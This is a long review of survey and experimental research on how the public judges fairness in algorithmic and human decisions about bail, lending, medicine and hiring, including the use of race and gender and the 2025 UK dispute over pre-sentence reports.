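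A table gave three figures for each decision-maker. In bail, it listed a crime rate for defendants whom the decision-maker had mistakenly released and separate false positive rates for white and minority defendants. In lending, it listed the share of loans that ended in default and the shares of low-risk white and minority applicants whom the bank wrongly turned down. The researchers varied each figure at random, between 10% and 50% in bail and between 0% and 10% in lending, to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

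They also estimated the effect of the gap between the two false positive rates, their measure of unfairness. They told respondents in the survey that such a gap raises concerns about racial discrimination, but respondents had to subtract one rate from the other themselves.

The table below shows how many percentage points less often people chose a decision-maker when a figure went from its best value to its worst. Each entry is the published coefficient multiplied by the figure's range, because the ranges differ.

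| Figure | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | 44 | 43 |
| Minority false positive rate | 32 | 36 |
| White false positive rate | 24 | 26 |
| Gap between the false positive rates | 8 | 8 |

The last row shows the extra penalty for inequality, on top of the penalty for the errors themselves. It is small in both settings. In bail, people valued closing a 20-point gap, half the maximum, about as much as cutting both false positive rates by 3 points. In lending, they valued closing a 5-point gap, also half the maximum, about as much as cutting both rates by 0.6 points.

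The rescaling hides the fact that a one-point change in any figure affected people's judgments about four times as much in lending as in bail. It seems unlikely that people mind an extra point of loan defaults four times as much as an extra point of crime, so they were probably judging each number against the others they had seen. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people rank the mistakes in the same order in both settings, but it doesn't show whether they feel more strongly about one setting.

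People also said they had similar priorities in the two settings. When Bansak and Paulson asked directly, 54% of the bail group put a low crime rate first and 58% of the loans group put a low default rate first. Equal false positive rates came first for 26% of the bail group and 24% of the loans group, and low false positive rates for 20% and 18%. But their choices between decision-makers implied that low error rates mattered much more to them than equal ones.

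Respondents minded false positives more when the victims were from minorities, which comes closer to a preference for marginalized groups. Suppose one judge wrongly detains 20% of low-risk white defendants and 30% of low-risk minority defendants, and another judge does the reverse. The gap is the same, but the coefficients imply that people would choose the second judge about 2 percentage points more often. The minority rate had about 1.3 times the weight of the white rate in bail and 1.4 times in lending, so the concern for minorities was about equally strong in both. It was stronger among Democrats and non-white respondents, and absent among Republicans.

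The setting seems to have had more effect on whether people wanted a human or an algorithm to decide. When choosing between the two, people picked the human 7.6 percentage points more often in bail and 4.3 points more often in lending, although humans and algorithms performed equally well on average. About 40% of the bail group thought real judges were both fairer than algorithms and better at keeping crime down, while 30% of the loans group held the equivalent view of bank managers.

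### When the gap is spelled out

In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) compared lending, insurance and healthcare. In each domain, each of the 1,975 participants chose four times between two algorithms. One was group-blind and more accurate overall, but it misclassified people from a particular group more often. The other, the equal-impact algorithm, was less accurate but removed that disadvantage.

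People chose the equal-impact algorithm 54.8% of the time in lending, 53.9% in insurance and 51.9% in healthcare. The differences from healthcare are small, but they are statistically significant because there were so many choices to analyse. Politics mattered far more. Democrats had an estimated 66% chance of choosing the equal-impact algorithm, compared with 33% for Republicans.

The domain also made no significant difference to how much people cared about each feature of the algorithms. In all three domains, people cared most about how much accuracy the equal-impact algorithm gave up and how badly the group-blind one treated the disadvantaged group. Telling people that the loan, insurance or treatment was scarce rather than abundant changed their choices by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

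Unlike Bansak and Paulson's respondents, these participants cared a good deal about gaps between groups. They chose the equal-impact algorithm 47% of the time when the group-blind algorithm was 5% more likely to misclassify the disadvantaged group, and 61% when it was 20% more likely.

A follow-up study of 594 people covered only loans and gave the errors as plain numbers. In the most unequal version, the group-blind algorithm wrongly refused 25 of every 100 qualified women and 5 of every 100 qualified men. Participants had an estimated 73% chance of choosing the equal-impact algorithm in that version, compared with 29% in a version where the gap between women and men was only 4 percentage points.

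The difference between the two studies may come from how they presented the gap. Mourali and colleagues stated its size and named the group that suffered. Bansak and Paulson's tables did neither, so participants had to subtract to find the gap. Participants who spent longer on the survey or had a college degree didn't give the gap more weight, which makes it less likely that people ignored it because the subtraction was too much trouble. But a gap that people have to work out for themselves may still seem less important than one that is labeled.

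### Asking which algorithm discriminates

Equality between groups matters even more when people are asked about discrimination. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) asked 100 online workers about algorithms that predict crime and another 100 about algorithms that predict skin cancer. Each question showed ten imaginary people, with their race, gender, actual outcome and the predictions of two algorithms. Participants chose the algorithm they thought was more discriminatory.

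The two algorithms in each pair were equally accurate overall, so participants never had to choose between equality and accuracy. After each answer, a program picked the next pair to narrow down which of four mathematical definitions of fairness the person seemed to be using. Each participant answered at most 20 questions.

Demographic parity was the definition that fitted most people. It requires an algorithm to give the same share of each group a positive prediction, such as "will reoffend", regardless of how many people in the group actually reoffend. It fitted 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario, a difference that could easily be due to chance (z is about 1.2).

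People gave group equality little weight in one study, but it explained most of their answers in another. The two results are compatible, because someone can think that an algorithm discriminates and still prefer it because it prevents more crime. The question people were asked seems to have mattered more than the domain.

One hint that the domain matters too comes from a smaller version of the experiment, in which the screen calculated the competing measures of fairness for participants. Demographic parity fitted the choices of 17 out of 20 people in the crime scenario but only 9 out of 20 in the cancer scenario. If these were separate groups of people, a difference at least that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Srivastava and colleagues treat the results as confirmation that most people favour demographic parity, although only the crime scenario produced a majority.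 The samples are tiny, though, and the researchers were testing the screen design, not the difference between crime and cancer.

They also asked people to choose between three algorithms that traded accuracy against equality. The most accurate was right for 99% of men and 89% of women, and the most equal was right for 86% of both, so the equal one was worse for women as well as men. People gave accuracy more weight when the stakes were high, both in medicine (skin cancer compared with flu) and in criminal justice (time in jail compared with the amount of bail). People could therefore judge algorithms differently in two domains only because more is at stake in one.

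### Why do the groups differ?

People may also accept a gap between groups more readily when they think it has an innocent cause. In the cancer scenario, for example, participants read that people with certain skin tones might have a higher risk, which gives anyone who believes it a reason to accept unequal predictions.

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, studied reasoning about infra-marginality, a statistical problem that arises when two groups have different distributions of risk. Even if an algorithm applies the same threshold to both groups, its error rates for them will usually differ. Unequal error rates alone therefore don't show that an algorithm held one group to a stricter standard.

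The researchers asked 85 people, most of whom knew something about machine learning, to judge systems for detecting cancer in two unnamed races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was right 88% of the time and a model trained only on Race B was right 78% of the time. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible combined systems:

- one that was 88% accurate for both races
- one that was 83% accurate for both
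- one that kept the original figures of 88% and 78%.

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants thought the combined system should be equally accurate for both races. When the separate models differed by 10 points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. They rated it above even the system that raised accuracy for Race B to 88% without lowering it for Race A, although the evidence for that comparison was weaker. This is strange if fairness is about how well people end up. Perhaps participants took the original figures as the natural starting point, or didn't believe that 88% for both was achievable.

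The amount of training data also seemed to matter. When the race with the less accurate model had more data, participants clearly preferred to keep the accuracy gap, perhaps because a shortage of data couldn't explain it. When that race had less data, the three ratings did not differ significantly. Tong and colleagues conclude that people accept a gap more readily when it comes from a harder task than when it comes from poor data. That is plausible, but they report no test of whether the preference differed between the two cases.

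The study covered only one medical scenario, so it provides no direct evidence about bail or hiring. But it suggests how the domain could change people's judgments without changing their principles. Someone might attribute a gap in cancer rates to biology and a gap in arrest rates to policing, and so accept unequal predictions from a hospital but not from a court.

### Which inputs are fair?

In *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, Albach (2021) asked online workers what information an algorithm should use in six domains: bail, child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. Including pilot surveys, 2,157 people took part. A conference paper by Albach and Wright (2021) has the same title.

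Each person in the main survey considered one domain and rated the fairness of using eight to ten pieces of information, such as criminal history in bail or income in lending. They also said whether each piece had certain properties, such as being relevant, private or changeable by choice. Albach then trained a statistical model to predict the fairness ratings from these properties.

A model trained on some of the bail answers correctly predicted 82.6% of the others. Models trained on the other five domains predicted the bail answers almost as well, at 81.4% on average. So whatever makes information seem fair to use in a loan decision also tends to make it seem fair in a bail decision. People still often disagreed about what was fair, even within a domain, and only 10 of the 56 pieces of information produced a high level of consensus.

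Relevance was by far the most useful property for predicting fairness ratings, and it often did as well alone as all eight properties did together. But people may call information "relevant" because they think it is fair to use. Albach therefore ran another survey that replaced relevance with a more specific property, whether the information would make decisions more accurate. Predictions got worse in five of the six domains, which suggests that some people had treated "relevant" as another word for "fair".

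Even so, perceived accuracy was usually a better predictor in Albach's study than the other seven properties combined. The exceptions were hospital care among non-white respondents and insurance among respondents who weren't men. People's judgments could also affect perceived accuracy, since someone who dislikes the use of some information may be reluctant to admit that it improves predictions.

The study's bail list included neither race nor gender. Gender appeared in four of the other domains, and race appeared only in hospital care. We therefore can't use the results to compare how acceptable people find race as an input across domains.

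### Race in medicine

Most Americans do accept race as an input in medicine. *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* (Diao, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reports a nationally weighted survey of 1,750 US adults. Of these, 79.8% wanted their physician to use all available information, including race, to make health decisions, while 20.1% wanted race left out.

The physician uses race to make predictions more accurate, as Wisconsin's risk tools use gender. An affirmative algorithm would move members of a disadvantaged group ahead of others with the same medical need. A person could consistently want race in a cancer calculator and reject any preference by race, so supporting the calculator does not imply support for an affirmative algorithm.

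The wording may also have raised the figure, because few people want a doctor to ignore available information. On a blunter question, 22.0% agreed that there were "no circumstances" in which a doctor should use their race, 49.7% disagreed, and more than a quarter did neither.

Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely to want race left out (28.8% and 30.4%) than White and Asian respondents (both about 17%). In the paired experiments, by contrast, non-white participants rated the affirmative bail algorithm more highly than white participants did. The questions and samples differed, but we would expect this pattern if people distinguish between using race to make a prediction and using it to help a group.

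Replacing race with something that sounds more neutral might not reassure people. When Diao and colleagues described an algorithm for predicting cancer risk, 8.8% of respondents were uncomfortable with its use of race, compared with 22.3% for zip code and 39.3% for income. More respondents were uncomfortable if the physician used race without asking (31.3%) than if the physician discussed how and why they were using it (8.3%).

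The pattern also appears outside the United States. In *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) report on their survey of 994 adults in 43 countries. Of those surveyed, 75.3% were comfortable with the use of race or ethnicity in clinical calculators, and 47.1% were comfortable with the use of postal codes.

They also describe how the same use of race can have opposite effects in medicine and in employment. Doctors judge a lung test by comparing the result with what they would expect from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Some formulas also adjust for race and set a lower expected result for Black people, so the same result looks healthier for a Black person than for a white one. This can help a Black applicant for a job that requires healthy lungs, and a 1978 US rule on cotton dust required such an adjustment to prevent employers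 from discriminating. But it can harm a Black patient by making a disease look milder than it is, which may delay treatment. Someone who wanted only to protect Black people from harm could therefore support the adjustment in hiring and oppose it in medicine.

### Group priorities and error rates

In a study by Lima and colleagues, people rated explicit priority for certain groups below equal treatment, and the gap was larger in bail than in hiring. When Bansak and Paulson gave people error rates, people's priorities hardly differed between bail and lending. The domain may therefore matter more when people judge an explicit group priority than when they trade off error rates.

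A plausible explanation is that people shown a table of error rates think about which mistakes to avoid, and they dislike crimes, unpaid loans and wrongful refusals wherever they happen. People told that an algorithm favours some groups may instead consider whether that institution should favour anyone, and their answer may differ between a court and an employer.

But this compares separate studies, none of which tested the idea directly. The studies differed in their second domain as well as in their question. Lending may be more like bail than hiring is, since a bank can approve everyone below a certain risk, just as a court can release everyone below a certain risk. The extra weight that people gave to minority false positives also counts somewhat against the idea. This extra weight is a mild group priority, and it was about equally strong in bail and lending, although nobody had announced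 it as a policy.

A direct test would randomly assign people to rate the same affirmative algorithm in either bail or hiring, based on one of two descriptions. Some would read that it favours marginalized groups, and others would see only its error rates for each group. If the distinction is right, ratings should differ clearly between bail and hiring with the first description and be similar with the second.

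## How do people judge the use of race and gender in bail algorithms and in court policy?

Most Americans don't want a bail algorithm to use a defendant's race. Many become less opposed when they learn that a race-blind score can overstate the risk that Black defendants pose. But correcting an overstated score is different from treating Black defendants more leniently, and people may accept one and reject the other.

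There is less evidence about court policies that don't involve algorithms. In 2025, British politicians argued over a sentencing guideline that mentioned ethnic minorities, but no pollster seems to have asked the public about it.

### Correction, information and leniency

A court can take a defendant's group into account in at least three ways. Suppose it releases everyone with a predicted risk below 30%, and its race-blind algorithm scores a Black defendant with three past arrests at 34%.

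If uneven policing has inflated a defendant's arrest record, the court could correct his risk score by using an algorithm that takes race into account. The corrected score might be 27%, low enough for him to be released under the same risk limit as everyone else.

The court might order a report on the defendant because its judges know less about people from his community. The report could help him by showing that his arrests were for trivial things, or hurt him by showing that he had threatened a witness.

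Or the court could be lenient. It would accept that his risk really is 34% but release him anyway because its limit for Black defendants is 35%.

The defendant may be released in all three cases, but for different reasons. If researchers showed that arrests predict reoffending equally well for both races, the argument for correction would fail, but the argument for leniency might still hold. Lima and colleagues didn't tell participants whether the affirmative bail algorithm corrected scores or granted leniency, so we don't know whether participants disliked the correction or the leniency.

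### Choosing between two tools

*Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021) reports a July 2020 survey of 1,009 Americans who matched the US population in sex, age and ethnicity. Participants chose between two tools for predicting how dangerous a defendant would be if released before trial. Half chose between a tool that used race and one that didn't, and the other half faced the same choice about gender.

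A control group of 126 people made the choice without further information. Of those asked about race, 90% preferred the race-blind tool, and 76% strongly preferred it. Of those asked about gender, 65% preferred the gender-blind tool. Only about 63 people answered each question, so the margins of error are about 7 percentage points for race and 12 for gender.

Many people gave moral reasons for keeping race out of the tool. One called the use of race racial profiling, and another said there was already far too much bias against minorities. People who wanted the tool to consider gender often gave a factual reason, and 55% of them mentioned that women commit fewer crimes.

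Another 120 people first read a short passage in which experts argued for the group-conscious tool. In the race version, the experts said that police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go. A race-blind tool doesn't account for this, so it overestimates the risk of Black defendants and underestimates the risk of white ones. In the gender version, the experts argued that a gender-blind score overstates women's risk, which is the reasoning behind Wisconsin's gender-specific tools.

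The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to 3 (strongly prefer the group-conscious one). For race, the control group averaged about −2.2, while people who had read the passage averaged close to zero. The difference was highly significant for race (p < 0.001) but only just significant for gender (p = 0.048), where opposition was weaker to begin with.

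An average near zero means that supporters and opponents roughly balanced each other, not that most people now wanted the race-conscious tool. Still, two paragraphs had removed most of a very strong preference. The passage had similar effects on 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers, whom the researchers surveyed over the next two months. The effect on lawyers is surprising because much of the case against classifying people by race comes from their profession.

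Nyarko and colleagues conclude that a large share of people see blindness as a way to get fair results, not as a moral rule that holds whatever the results. This seems right, but participants heard only one side, from unnamed experts, and answered immediately. In a real political debate, opponents would reply that a race-conscious score judges a defendant partly by what other people of his race have done. We don't know how much of the change in participants' views would remain after they heard that argument.

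### Did people want accuracy or more releases?

The passage was an argument for correction, and participants seem to have taken it that way. Many who chose the race-conscious tool said it would predict better. Only two participants clearly said they chose it because it would release more Black defendants.

A larger group of 613 people saw figures from a hypothetical study instead of an argument. The blind tool released 50 of 100 Black defendants and 50 of 100 white defendants. The race-conscious tool also released 100 defendants in total, of whom 30, 45, 50, 55 or 70 were Black, depending on the version. Participants choosing about gender saw the same figures for women and men.

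The more Black or female defendants the group-conscious tool released, the more people supported it. A wish for equal release rates can't fully explain this, because the blind tool already released half of each group, while one version of the group-conscious tool released 70 Black defendants and 30 white ones. Perhaps some participants thought the courts would still treat Black defendants too harshly at equal rates, or just wanted fewer of them in jail.

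But even the version with 70 Black releases won less support for the race-conscious tool than the passage did. Nyarko and colleagues suggest that people found the examples in the passage easier to relate to. Unlike the numbers, the passage also gave a reason for using race.

Both tools also released the same number of defendants, 100 of 200, so each additional Black defendant released meant one fewer white defendant released. The researchers didn't vary these features separately, so we can't tell which one kept support low.

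To keep the choice simple, Nyarko and colleagues didn't tell participants how many of the released defendants would commit crimes. None of the written answers suggested that participants wanted this information, but an opponent of the policy would surely bring it up.

The researchers propose that designers build a blind and a group-conscious version of each tool, and use the group-conscious one only if it benefits the disadvantaged group. This goes further than correcting errors, because a court that fixed errors only when the fix helped one group would be favouring that group. No one who read the passage was asked to approve of that.

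### What did people expect the tool to do?

Nyarko and colleagues also argue that people oppose race-conscious tools partly because they expect the tools to harm Black defendants. The control group answered almost exactly like people who had learned that the race-conscious tool would release fewer than half of Black defendants. The researchers reason that the control group would have viewed the tool more favourably if it had expected a better result.

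A weakness of this argument is that three-quarters of the control group had already picked the most negative answer, so bad news could not have lowered the ratings much. People who expected the tool to make no difference to Black defendants might have answered the same way.

But other evidence makes the expectation plausible. In 2020, the psychologists Nicholas Scurich and Daniel Krauss reported a survey of 420 Californians about a state law that would have replaced cash bail with risk algorithms. According to *Bail reform*, Palo Alto University's summary of the study, only 16% thought the new system would reduce racial and economic disparities. Most of the others were about evenly split between expecting no effect and expecting the disparities to get worse. People with that view of algorithms in general would probably not assume an algorithm was using race to help Black defendants.

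After choosing a tool, participants in Nyarko and colleagues' study read two reasons for leaving race out and picked the one closer to their own view. The process reason was that sorting people by race is wrong, because a decision about one Black defendant would then depend on what other Black defendants had done. The outcome reason was that using race could put more Black defendants in jail. In the control group, 25% picked the outcome reason, compared with 32% of the other participants.

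The passage had a bigger effect on people who picked the outcome reason, as we would expect. But people who picked the process reason also became more favourable to race-conscious tools when those tools would lead to the release of more Black defendants. Some of them apparently cared more about outcomes than their answer implied. The question also didn't suit people who wanted the tool to use race, because both available answers were reasons not to use it.

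The passage was effective, but in the paired experiments, reading about the history of discrimination in bail did not noticeably raise ratings of the affirmative algorithm. The history described wrongs that courts had done to a group, while the passage described a mistake in the score. A person can want a mistake fixed without thinking that the courts owe the group anything. The studies also differed in other ways. For example, one asked people to choose between two tools, and the other asked them to rate a single algorithm. Still, the different results are what we would expect if people accept correction more easily than leniency.

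### Is race a fair thing to know?

Earlier surveys had asked about race as one input among many. *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2016) reported a survey of 100 American online workers, who were asked whether it was fair to use each of nine facts to estimate an offender's risk of reoffending. They were then asked whether using a fact would be fair if it made the estimate more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it made Black people more likely than white people to be rated as higher risk. The table shows how many people said yes for four of the nine facts.

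| Information | Fair | Fair if more accurate | Fair if it raises Black people's risk ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

The promise of accuracy doubled support for using race, but it remained a minority view. For gender, the same promise produced a small majority.

The 21% who accepted the use of race don't seem to support an affirmative algorithm, since most of them would apparently have accepted using race even if it made Black people look riskier. The researchers didn't ask whether people would accept using race if it lowered Black defendants' scores, so the survey doesn't show how many would have supported that.

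People don't object to every racial gap. When the gap came from defendants' records of prior offences, 83% still thought it fair to use the information. Someone who believes that those records partly reflect biased policing might disagree, but the question didn't mention that possibility.

Two years later, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, put similar questions to 200 workers and found the same pattern. They also asked how fair it was to use each of 30 facts to predict whether someone the police had stopped was carrying an illegal weapon. People again rated sex and race among the least fair to use. They were more accepting of using a person's match to a relevant description, even though a description can include physical traits. So people may tolerate using someone's appearance when it connects that person to a particular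 crime, but object when it only places the person in a group.

In the most recent of these surveys, from December 2021, 329 Americans rated the fairness of using eight inputs to bail algorithms on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated race the least fair (Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues, 2022, *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*). Conservatives rated it fairer than liberals did, with a gap of about 0.8 points between the two ends of the political scale. White and non-white respondents differed by only 0.05 points, and the estimate is precise enough that a gap of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely.

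Both results seem inconsistent with the paired experiments, where non-white participants rated the affirmative bail algorithm higher than white participants did, and liberals were, if anything, more sympathetic to it than conservatives. The difference is probably due to wording, because the 2021 survey asked about using race without specifying the purpose. A liberal who imagined the algorithm treating Black defendants as more dangerous would object to it, but might welcome one that favoured those defendants.

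Beliefs about facts also seem to affect whether people think it is fair to use other kinds of information. For *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues surveyed 576 people about ten types of information that COMPAS collects, such as a defendant's current charges and school grades. Race wasn't one of them. The researchers predicted fairness judgments from people's answers about properties such as relevance, as Albach later did in six domains, and they were right more than 85% of the time. People disagreed mostly about those properties rather than how to weigh them. If the same is true of race, that would help explain why a short passage about policing could change so many answers.

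### When being race-blind has a cost

Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, asked 502 online workers to compare bail algorithms with different flaws. In one version, the first algorithm used defendants' race and granted bail to 53% of both white and Black defendants. The second didn't use race and granted bail to 65% of one group and 41% of the other. Other versions compared an algorithm that used race with one whose accuracy or false positive rate differed between the groups.

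Participants did not significantly prefer either algorithm in any of these comparisons. The results are therefore too weak to support Nyarko and colleagues' summary of the study as finding a general preference for blind algorithms. Each version had only about 40 participants, so the study could easily have missed a moderate preference in either direction. Opinion was divided, with at least 24% of participants preferring each algorithm in every comparison.

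Participants also rated each algorithm separately. When the race-blind algorithm gave bail to more Black defendants than white ones, 81% called it mostly or completely fair. No other algorithm in the study got such a clearly favourable rating, including the race-blind one that favoured white defendants by the same margin. But across the study, the researchers found no statistically significant effect of which group was worse off, so this difference is only weak evidence that people accept outcomes that favour Black defendants as long as nobody uses race to produce them.

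Harrison and colleagues told participants only that the algorithm had no knowledge of race. Most participants seem to have concluded that race played no part in the result. Only about 6% of the explanations for such algorithms suggested that the gap might mean race or some other sensitive fact was affecting the result through the other inputs.

These results are several years old, and later studies have asked more directly about the effects on each group. Bansak and Paulson's respondents gave extra weight to wrongful detentions of minority defendants, but people in the paired experiments rated an openly affirmative bail algorithm well below an equal-treatment one. People may be willing to give minority defendants some extra protection from mistakes but dislike a policy that puts them first.

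None of these studies isolated leniency. To do that, researchers would have to tell participants that the scores are accurate for every group and then ask whether the court should release some groups at a higher risk than others.

People seem to accept some kinds of leniency by group. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019) reports a survey of online workers about what could ethically affect a defendant's sentence. Most thought race should make no difference, and they thought the same of gender, though with less confidence. But they considered age morally relevant, and generally thought younger defendants deserved more leniency. Perhaps people think youth, unlike race, makes someone less responsible for a crime.

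### Gender in a Wisconsin court

Judges have also had to decide whether a court may use group membership to make a score more accurate. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin court had used COMPAS in sentencing him and that the tool considered his gender. According to Nyarko and colleagues, the state's Supreme Court held that considering gender didn't violate his right to due process, because the purpose was to make predictions more accurate. It also found too little evidence that gender had affected his sentence.

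The court didn't rule on whether using gender violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Its reasoning also doesn't extend easily to race, because US courts demand a stronger justification when the government classifies people by race than by gender. The decision is a precedent for correction, but it doesn't support leniency.

### Pre-sentence reports in England and Wales

A similar argument arose in England and Wales over the information courts receive about offenders. Before sentencing, a court can ask the probation service for a pre-sentence report. Daniel Alge's article for The Conversation, *New sentencing guidelines will make the UK's justice system more fair*, explains that the report covers the offender's background, the circumstances of the offence and the risk of further harm. The report ends by proposing a sentence, which the judge does not have to follow.

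In March 2025, the Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for judges, published a guideline listing offenders for whom a report would "normally be considered necessary". The list included women, young adults, people caring for relatives, victims of domestic abuse, people with addictions, and people from ethnic, cultural and faith minorities.

The Council was responding partly to unequal sentences. A 2017 government-commissioned review by the politician David Lammy had found that, for drug offences, the odds of going to prison were 240% higher for ethnic minority offenders than for white ones, according to an opinion piece in the New Statesman (2025). That is 3.4 times the odds, not 3.4 times the probability. If 20% of white offenders went to prison, for example, about 46% of minority offenders would. By 2022, the Council had already added a direction about minority defendants to several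 guidelines, according to *Sentencing Black & Ethnic Minority Offenders* (Roberts and Ashworth, 2022).

The opposition's justice spokesman, Robert Jenrick, attacked the new list as "two-tier" justice and said it would make prison less likely for minorities. In *Two-Tier Justice* (2025), the think tank Policy Exchange argued that treating people differently by ethnicity or religion breaks the principle of equality before the law.

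The Labour government agreed with much of this. In a statement recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 3rd April 2025* (2025), it acknowledged "very real inequalities" in the justice system. But it said that a report makes a judge less likely to jail an offender, and that requesting reports more often for some groups creates a "perception of differential treatment".

The Council's chairman, Lord Justice William Davis, rejected the charge of leniency in a letter to the justice secretary, *The Imposition of community and custodial sentences guideline* (Davis, 2025). He wrote that a report informs the judge but does not decide the sentence. It can count against offenders, for example by showing that they don't understand the harm they did to the victim. Judges could decide that someone on the list didn't need a report, and could order one for someone who wasn't on it. Davis conceded that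 if the guideline made prison less likely for people simply because of their ethnicity, it "would be open to proper criticism".

The two sides agreed that leniency by ethnicity would be wrong, but disagreed about whether the guideline amounted to it. Davis is right that a report can contain good or bad news, but its average effect depends on what the judge would do without it. If a judge is about to send ten people to prison, reports on all ten might persuade her to spare three of them. The reports could also lengthen some sentences, but they couldn't increase the number of people in prison. If she were about to give all ten a community sentence, the reports could only increase that number. A rule that leads to more reports on one group can therefore change that group's chance of prison even if every report is impartial.

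Davis's letter gives some evidence that reports affect outcomes. He mentioned recent appeal cases involving pregnant offenders and sole carers of young children, and wrote that the outcome would have been different if the court had had a report. He probably meant that the sentences would have been lighter, though he didn't say so. The letter gives no such evidence for ethnic minorities; Davis said only that judges may know less about them.

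Neither side wanted judges to have less information. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill*, one MP said that reports should be available to everyone or to no one. The justice secretary, Shabana Mahmood, replied that she supported the existing law, under which a court must get a report unless it considers one unnecessary. The Council made its list because it had evidence that courts didn't always get reports when they needed them. Requiring reports for everyone would meet the objection about equal treatment, if the probation service had enough staff to write them.

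On 1 April 2025, the government introduced a bill that would stop guidelines on pre-sentence reports from referring to offenders' "personal characteristics", including race, religion and cultural background, as the law reform charity JUSTICE explains in *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill*. JUSTICE objected that the bill would make it harder for the Council to ensure that courts get reports when they need them. The Council delayed the guideline under the threat of legislation, according to *Turning a spotlight on stop and search*, by the campaign group StopWatch.

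### What did the British public think?

The row doesn't show what the public thought. Politicians claimed to speak for public confidence, but no poll seems to have asked people whether ethnicity should be a reason to order a report. The Council had consulted the public on the guideline between November 2023 and February 2024, and Davis described the responses as generally supportive. But people choose whether to respond, and those who do are often professionals or campaigners.

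The closest poll covers sentencing more broadly. *Course Correction* (Rajah and Burns, 2025), a report for the research group More in Common, found that 83% of Britons wanted people who commit minor or non-violent crimes to get community sentences instead of prison in some or all cases. Fewer said so when asked about offenders with particular characteristics or circumstances. For parents of young children, for instance, the most common answer was a community sentence in some cases, and fewer than one in ten people said in all cases.

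This suggests that Britons think the crime should matter more than the person. The poll doesn't show what they would think of the guideline, because its questions were about punishment, not reports, and the published results don't include a question on ethnicity. It isn't safe to guess what people from ethnic minorities would say either, because in the same poll they were generally more positive than white people about how well the justice system was working.

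Some Britons may have seen the guideline as a remedy for bias and others as a new bias, depending on how they thought the system already treated people. Britons disagree in this way about the police. In YouGov's *Two-tier policing* (2026), 45% of ethnic minority adults said that the police treat white people more leniently than others. Among white adults, 21% agreed, while 28% said that the police are stricter with white people. If people are similarly divided about the courts, they could disagree about a policy like the Council's even if they all wanted judges to treat everyone the same.

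## How do people judge group preference in hiring, with and without an algorithm?

Most Americans support affirmative action in general but oppose giving Black applicants preference for a job. These views can be consistent, because affirmative action ranges from advertising a job more widely to choosing one candidate over another. When an algorithm screens applicants, people consider the procedure fairest if it ignores group membership. It is less clear whether they would object more to a preference from an algorithm or from a recruiter. Decades of polls about employers are a good guide to opinion on algorithms only if people judge preferences from both in the same way.

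### From the general idea to a particular hire

Gallup asks Americans, "Do you generally favor or oppose affirmative action programs for racial minorities?" without explaining what such programs do. In 2021, the latest year in Gallup's *Race Relations*, 62% were in favour and 33% opposed. Support had grown from 47% in 2001. When Gallup asked about programs for women, 66% were in favour.

The General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running academic survey of US adults, tells respondents that some people want preference for Black workers "because of past discrimination", while others call this wrong "because it discriminates against whites". It then asks whether they are "for or against preferential hiring and promotion of blacks". According to Gallup's *Affirmative Action and Public Opinion*, 72% were against it in 2018, and 43% were strongly against it.

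In the same year, 61% told Gallup they favoured affirmative action for racial minorities. Only 28% in the other survey did not oppose preferential hiring, so if both surveys represented the public accurately, at least 33% of Americans supported affirmative action but opposed preferential hiring.

The Pew Research Center found a similar split in 2019. It asked whether employers should consider race and ethnicity as well as qualifications "in order to increase diversity in the workplace", or only qualifications, "even if it results in less diversity in the workplace". Of those surveyed, 74% chose qualifications only, but 75% said it was very or somewhat important for employers to promote racial and ethnic diversity. By the same arithmetic, about half the public wanted employers to promote diversity without considering race when they hire.

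The General Social Survey (GSS) also has a milder question (*fehire*), about whether employers should make "special efforts to hire and promote qualified women" because of past discrimination. By unweighted counts, about 60% of people who gave an answer in 2024 agreed and 21% disagreed. Population figures may differ somewhat because the counts are unweighted.

| Policy | Survey | In favour |
|---|---|---|
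| Affirmative action programs for women | Gallup, 2021 | 66% |
| Affirmative action programs for racial minorities | Gallup, 2021 | 62% |
| Special efforts to hire and promote qualified women | General Social Survey, 2024 | 60% |
| Preference for Black people in hiring and promotion | General Social Survey, 2018 | 28% at most |
| Race as a factor alongside qualifications | Pew, 2019 | 26% at most |

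Most of the large drop in the table presumably comes from the difference in policy, not from people caring more about women than about racial minorities. In 2018, Gallup's two questions differed by only 4 points. In the GSS that year, about 73% agreed with special efforts for women, at least 45 points more than favoured preference for Black people.

But the questions differ in other ways. The GSS question about preference mentions who might lose, while Gallup's mentions only who would benefit. The word "qualified" may also reassure people that the women could do the job. So we can't tell from these questions exactly what puts people off.

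Pollsters have long known that a question's wording affects how much support people express for group preference. In 2005, Gallup reported that support in major polls over the previous five years had ranged from 38%, when the question used the term "racial preferences", to 64%.

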